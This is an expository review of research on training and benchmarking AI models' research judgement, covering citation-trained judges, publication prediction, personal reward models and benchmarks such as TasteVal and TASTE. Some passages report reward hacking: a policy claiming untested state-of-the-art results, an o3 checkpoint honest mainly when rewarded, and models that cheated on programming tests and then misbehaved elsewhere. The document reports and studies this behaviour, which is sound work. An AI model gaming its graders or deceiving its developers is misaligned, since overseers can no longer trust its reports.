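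This only partly answers the objection. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the judge never sees two ideas for the same goal with different outcomes, and it could learn to predict citations largely from the goal. That would not help it rank the ideas in a GRPO group, which all share a goal. Training a judge on the goals alone would show how much of the 48.0% they account for.

### Fashion and field size

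A more basic objection is that citations measure attention, which depends on how many people work in a field and what currently excites them. Kale and colleagues divide citations by a paper's age but do not adjust for its field within computer science. Suppose papers average 20 citations a year in a large field and 4 in a small one. On Kale and colleagues' scale, an average paper in the large field counts as high impact, but a paper in the small field with 8 citations a year, twice the average there, counts only as medium.

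Tong and colleagues do more to correct for this. They matched papers by field and date. They also tested the judge on pairs by the same computer-science researcher, published in the same quarter and narrow area, and separately on pairs about closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points in these tests, so the judge had learned more than which authors, institutions and broad topics attract citations. The trained judge also predicted which of two conference submissions got higher review scores 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. Fashion affects review scores too, but reviewers do not base them simply on citation counts.

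Choosing a promising topic is part of research taste, but a judge that compares only papers on the same topic cannot learn which topics deserve more attention. Without this correction for topic, the judge may learn to favour whatever was popular when its training data ended. Citations alone cannot distinguish popular topics from those worth pursuing.

Citations also reflect the finished paper, including its execution, writing and publicity. A good idea carried out badly gets a low label, and work that becomes influential only after many years may also get one. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the problem of delayed recognition and suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

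### What the citation judges taught

Both citation studies used LLM judges to evaluate the ideas. In Tong and colleagues' study, a panel of three frontier models picked which of two ideas had more potential impact. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of comparisons with its starting version and 54.2% of comparisons with the panel's own members.

Much of that improvement did not require training the judge on citations. When Tong and colleagues used the judge before citation training, the resulting policy still won 73.0% of comparisons with its starting version. That is 23 points above an even result, compared with 31.5 points for the best policy. Citation training helped, but most of the gain could have come from rewarding ideas for sounding promising, which any language model could judge.

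In the study by Kale and colleagues, three OpenAI models judged whether a new idea was impactful compared with the published idea for the same goal. By majority vote, 30.7% of ideas passed before training and 51.7% after reinforcement learning. The judges disagreed widely about the trained policy's ideas, with GPT-5.1 passing 19.9% and GPT-4.1 passing 81.8%. All three rated the trained policy higher, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

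In one published example, the trained policy proposed a system for detecting fake faces and wrote that it would "achieve state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built or tested it. Kale and colleagues present the idea as impactful because of its concrete technical detail. The policy may have learned that descriptions of successful work earn high scores, which would resemble the preference for confident detail that ARGO found in OpenAI's reward model. One example does not show how common such claims are, but they would be easy to count.

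### Publication decisions and one person's taste

A journal's decision comes sooner than citations and involves experts who have read the work. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned models to predict which of four publication tiers a research pitch had reached. Across eight social sciences, the accuracy of the best model for each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for random guessing.

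In management research, the best model scored 59.2%, the majority vote of a group of expert gatekeepers scored 41.6%, and frontier models without this training averaged 31.1%. The comparison with experts favors the model because it was trained on many past decisions in the format used for the test, while experts normally judge a full paper. The model also predicts what journals accept, so any bias in their decisions carries over to its judgments.

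The models were more confident when they were right, and their most confident predictions were very accurate. A developer could use only those predictions as rewards and have people judge the rest. However, Gong and colleagues tested the models as evaluators, and a policy trained on their scores might still find ideas that the models confidently overrate.

Citations and publication decisions average the judgments of many people. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate reward model for each researcher. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Three language models also rated the ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of ratings, then tested how often each one ranked two new ideas in the same order as a given person.

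| Person whose preferences were tested | Trained on that person's ratings | Trained on the other person's ratings | Trained on a language model's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

The two people's tastes were similar enough that each person's reward model predicted the other's choices fairly well. Reward models trained on language models' ratings did much worse, and one fell below the 50% expected from guessing. They also received a literature review that the others did not, which makes the comparison less exact, and two people are a small sample. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the citation studies, where only language models judged the trained ideas, and about Ye and Benton's use of a language model as the expert.

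Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy built on Qwen3-8B. They expected the policy to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so they added several defences. A language model first rewrote each idea in neutral language, so that persuasive wording could not raise its score. Another judge subtracted points for faults such as repackaging existing work or presenting expected results as established, as the fake-face proposal did. Ideas over 2,000 characters also lost points.

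Each of the two researchers compared ideas from their own personal policy with ideas from GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, without knowing which was which. One preferred the personal policy's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. If neither researcher had a real preference, the personal policies would still win at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8% of the time, so the evidence from people is suggestive but weak.

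The quality judge mattered more than the taste model when Gu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models, in the researcher's role. Terra preferred the full method to a version without the taste model in 51 of 76 comparisons, and to a version without the quality judge in 69 of 76, even though that second version was still rewarded for matching Terra's taste.

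## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to research judgement

Learned judges of research are expensive to build, and policies learn to exploit them. Developers would need them less if training on mathematics, code and other measurable tasks also taught models to choose good questions and abandon bad plans. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes AI companies as betting that practice on millions of verifiable tasks will produce general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

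Benchmarks of commercial models give some idea of how good their research judgement has become. They are weaker evidence about what produced it, because developers do not publish the mix of rewards used in training.

### Designing experiments with a score in view

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments when they can see the results of earlier ones. The benchmark has eight machine-learning problems in areas such as choosing pre-training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on one GPU and reports a validation score, and the model under test then decides what to try next. The final score comes from hidden test data. Because the coding agent is always the same, differences in score between models mostly reflect their choice of experiments.

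Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who used the same coding agent and had the same budget of 40 GPU-hours. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. If that attempt reached its final score after 40 GPU-hours and a model reached the same score after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

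The multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But their final scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The two measures can diverge because late improvements take a lot of compute. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score. A model that finishes 0.1 ahead of the expert then has a multiplier of 2, and one that finishes 0.3 ahead has a multiplier of 8. A modest gain in score can therefore produce a large gain in the multiplier, which measures compute saved.

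Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. To find out how much the models relied on this, they hid the validation data and the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the score while they worked, so the comparison understates how well the models would do against experts who couldn't.

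Without a score, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets to match its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and those results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Finding a good substitute measure is part of research judgement, and the newer model seems to be better at it.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than random variation. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model classify 540 submissions, and it found no new inventions from the models or the experts, so the tasks may not have required invention.

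### Choosing between proposals before anyone runs them

Researchers have to make many decisions before they have a score. In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. Simply repeating the last score gives an error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation between runs prevents the average error from falling below about 0.211. Models have closed half of the gap between these two figures, but their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Models' ability to predict results thus seems to be improving fairly slowly, even on tasks where the right answer can eventually be measured.

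In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement where the only standard is what researchers prefer. They started with 93 human-written proposals for AI safety research and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have motivated them. After discarding poor questions and adding some of their own, they had 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, so the benchmark tests whether a model can rank proposals written by a model, as a judge does during training.

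Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They had about six minutes per proposal for the first rating and another four for the discussion. To measure the quality of the labels, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. Agreement was 53% before discussion, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it was 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

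The final benchmark keeps only these confident judgements, and only when the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert accuracy. Some labels are probably wrong, so even a perfect judge would score below 100%. If the labels and the other researchers' scores are equally reliable and their errors are independent, a perfect judge would agree with the labels about 87% of the time.

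None of the 19 models tested reached the experts' 77%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. The models were released between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, but newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both ranked near the top on general tests of agents.

Fable 5's lead could partly be luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. Both tests use the same small set of pairs, so they don't independently confirm its lead.

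Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A judge used in GRPO has to make the second kind of comparison, because GRPO compares attempts at a single prompt.

Part of the problem was that the models seemed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. This consideration seemed to drive 42% of their judgements on pairs of proposals with a shared question, and removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. The mistake seems easier to fix than a general lack of judgement.

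The comparison also favours the experts, because they could talk to a colleague before giving their final scores and the models could not. Before discussion, the experts hardly agreed with one another. TASTE does not establish which proposals would have led to better research, since nobody carried them out.

Models may do better in the middle of a project, when they can see what has already happened. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* gives second-hand figures from Anthropic's comparison of next steps proposed by models and researchers in real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposals were rated above the researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. These figures would be weaker evidence if the judge was a language model, since it might favour proposals that resemble its own.

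### Judging arguments

Results on more abstract work are better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of reasoning about questions that experiments cannot easily settle. The largest, with 60% of the weight, has models rate arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and compares their ratings with those of human experts. Another 20% tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. For example, a model should not consider two events together more likely than one of them alone. The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

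Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6, on a scale where 0 means random guessing. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. The model's results on the other two benchmarks were very different.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Standard | Result for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Designs experiments and sees their scores | Measured results | 1.12 times the best experts' efficiency, on four tasks |
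| TASTE | Chooses between two research proposals | Researchers' preferences | Near chance |
| Conceptual Reasoning Index | Rates arguments, states beliefs and solves decision problems | Experts' ratings, logical consistency and an answer key | 73.6 out of a possible 91 or so |

Two-fifths of the index can be scored exactly and the rest relies on human ratings, but performance has been rising on both parts, so the pattern does not fit a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work. One likely difference between arguments and proposals is that a flaw in an argument is often visible on the page, while the value of a proposal depends on experiments that nobody has run. The experts who rated arguments also followed a detailed rubric and agreed with each other well, so models had a more consistent standard to match. With only 92 pairs, TASTE could also be too small to detect a modest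 amount of skill.

### Which research tasks agents can finish

Figures from actual research work are also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that the increase may partly reflect changes in what researchers give to agents. If researchers learned which tasks agents handle well, the rate could rise with no change in the models' ability.

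Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. If success depended only on verifiability, agents would do better at the serving code, because tests can check whether it works and how fast it is, while deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy takes some judgement. The code may be harder because it has to fit into a large existing system, and a mistake anywhere can make the whole task fail. Neither category involves deciding what to research, so the figures are weak evidence about the broadest kind of judgement.

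### Argument, experiment and repeated attempts

Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, the goal is to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. In ordinary empirical science, the questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was worth running or how to interpret it, but further experiments and mathematics can help answer them. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the effects of future AI, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith expects evaluation to be hardest there, because disagreements in such fields are common and tend to last.

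Carlsmith counts work as conceptual when it has to be evaluated before any experiment can inform the evaluation. Choosing between two untested TASTE proposals meets that definition, even though the proposals are all for empirical research, which should put them in Carlsmith's middle group. The researchers' 53% agreement before discussion suggests that choosing an experiment can be as contentious as philosophy, even if interpreting the result is not.

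Carlsmith also gives reasons why conceptual work might be easier to automate. Feedback on an argument does not have to wait for an experiment, and models are already useful in philosophical discussion. The rising scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index are the best evidence for this optimistic view, but they mainly concern the evaluation of single arguments. Someone planning a research programme has to weigh many arguments together and notice the ones that nobody has made.

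Even if good judgement did carry over from checkable tasks, developers would need to know that the model was using it honestly. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, which includes studying how a model behaves when it moves from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. A model like the o3 checkpoint that kept its promise mainly when it expected honesty to be rewarded might recognise the better research plan and still recommend the one it expected the grader to like. Carlsmith thinks automated empirical research could help by testing oversight methods on a large scale, but a model that was deliberately deceiving its developers could distort the results.

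Patel's argument concerns practice more than evaluation. The newsletter TheSequence quotes Patel's claim that "grindability is just as important as verifiability", meaning that a model also needs to be able to make many attempts using few resources. A business strategy has a measurable result in the long run, but a company may get only one attempt in several years, while a model can restart a programming problem thousands of times in an afternoon. Cooper and colleagues quote a similar observation from a report by the evaluator METR, which found agents exceptionally strong on problems where checking progress and trying many approaches take few resources.

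Mathematics, code and board games have both properties, so success in them can't show which one matters more. TasteVal's hidden-score tasks come closer to separating the two, since they removed the official score but left experiments easy to run. The multiplier roughly halved but did not collapse, which weakly supports the idea that being able to run experiments easily is valuable in itself. However, part of the experiments' value came from tests that the models built, so the models still had an imperfect form of verification.

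The best reply to Patel is that models may learn to need fewer attempts. The optimists Patel describes expect more training to overcome weaknesses such as the need for large amounts of data. TasteVal's multiplier measures how much a model gets out of each hour of experiments, which is close to measuring how few attempts it needs, and the multiplier has risen quickly. But with 40 GPU-hours, a model can still try an idea, see it fail and try another. A clinical trial may allow only one attempt, and TasteVal doesn't test how well a model would choose it.

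### Transfer between tasks that are hard to verify

Developers might instead train directly on a benchmark like TASTE and hope that the improvement spreads to other kinds of judgement. But if progress on one such benchmark readily improved the others, models would probably already be much better at hard-to-verify work. When Baig and colleagues put examples of researchers' preferences in the prompt, the examples helped some models but not others, and models often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training on those preferences could teach the same shortcuts.

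There is some evidence on the other side. When Goel and colleagues trained a model on medical research plans, its plans for machine-learning research also improved. Language models graded the plans in both fields using similar rubrics, so some of what carried over may have been a style of planning that such graders score highly. Still, habits such as respecting the stated constraints are useful in any field. With several independent benchmarks, a developer could train on some and use the rest to check whether judgement had improved more widely. TASTE's 92 pairs are too few for much training, but its method of collecting labels could produce more.

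### Why a rising score does not identify the reward

If a new model designs better experiments than the last one, its developer may have trained it on more mathematics and code, which would support the hope of transfer. But the developer may also have used execution rewards from research tasks much like those in the benchmark, or a reward model trained on experts' criticism of research plans. A larger pretrained model could also have improved the score without any change to the rewards. Any of these would make scores rise with release date, so the trend alone cannot distinguish them. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that progress on TasteVal may be a by-product of general improvement, and that companies may not yet be training for experimental judgement directly. They cannot confirm this from their data, because only the companies know what they trained on.

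Scores can rise without new training. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high, a gain equal to about six weeks of progress at the recent rate. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement, but longer reasoning also raised the multiplier across the other settings they tried.

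Opus 5's low score on TASTE does not prove that training on checkable tasks fails to improve judgement, since the model might have scored even lower without that training. Testing whether the training helps requires comparing copies of one model that differ only in the reward used to train them.

Some of the controlled experiments described earlier approach the question. In Tao and colleagues' pass-or-fail runs, training on easily checked mathematics problems raised accuracy on hard-to-match ones by 10 points, but training on the hard-to-match problems did not help with the easy ones. Every problem in these tests had a known answer, however, so the gain shows transfer between kinds of mathematics and not to open-ended work. (Whether a method discovered by an agent works on new datasets, as in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, is a separate matter, because it concerns the method and not the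 agent's judgement.)

In Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, though this happened much less consistently in open models. Training on checkable tasks can therefore change behaviour on open-ended ones, but the change in these experiments was for the worse.
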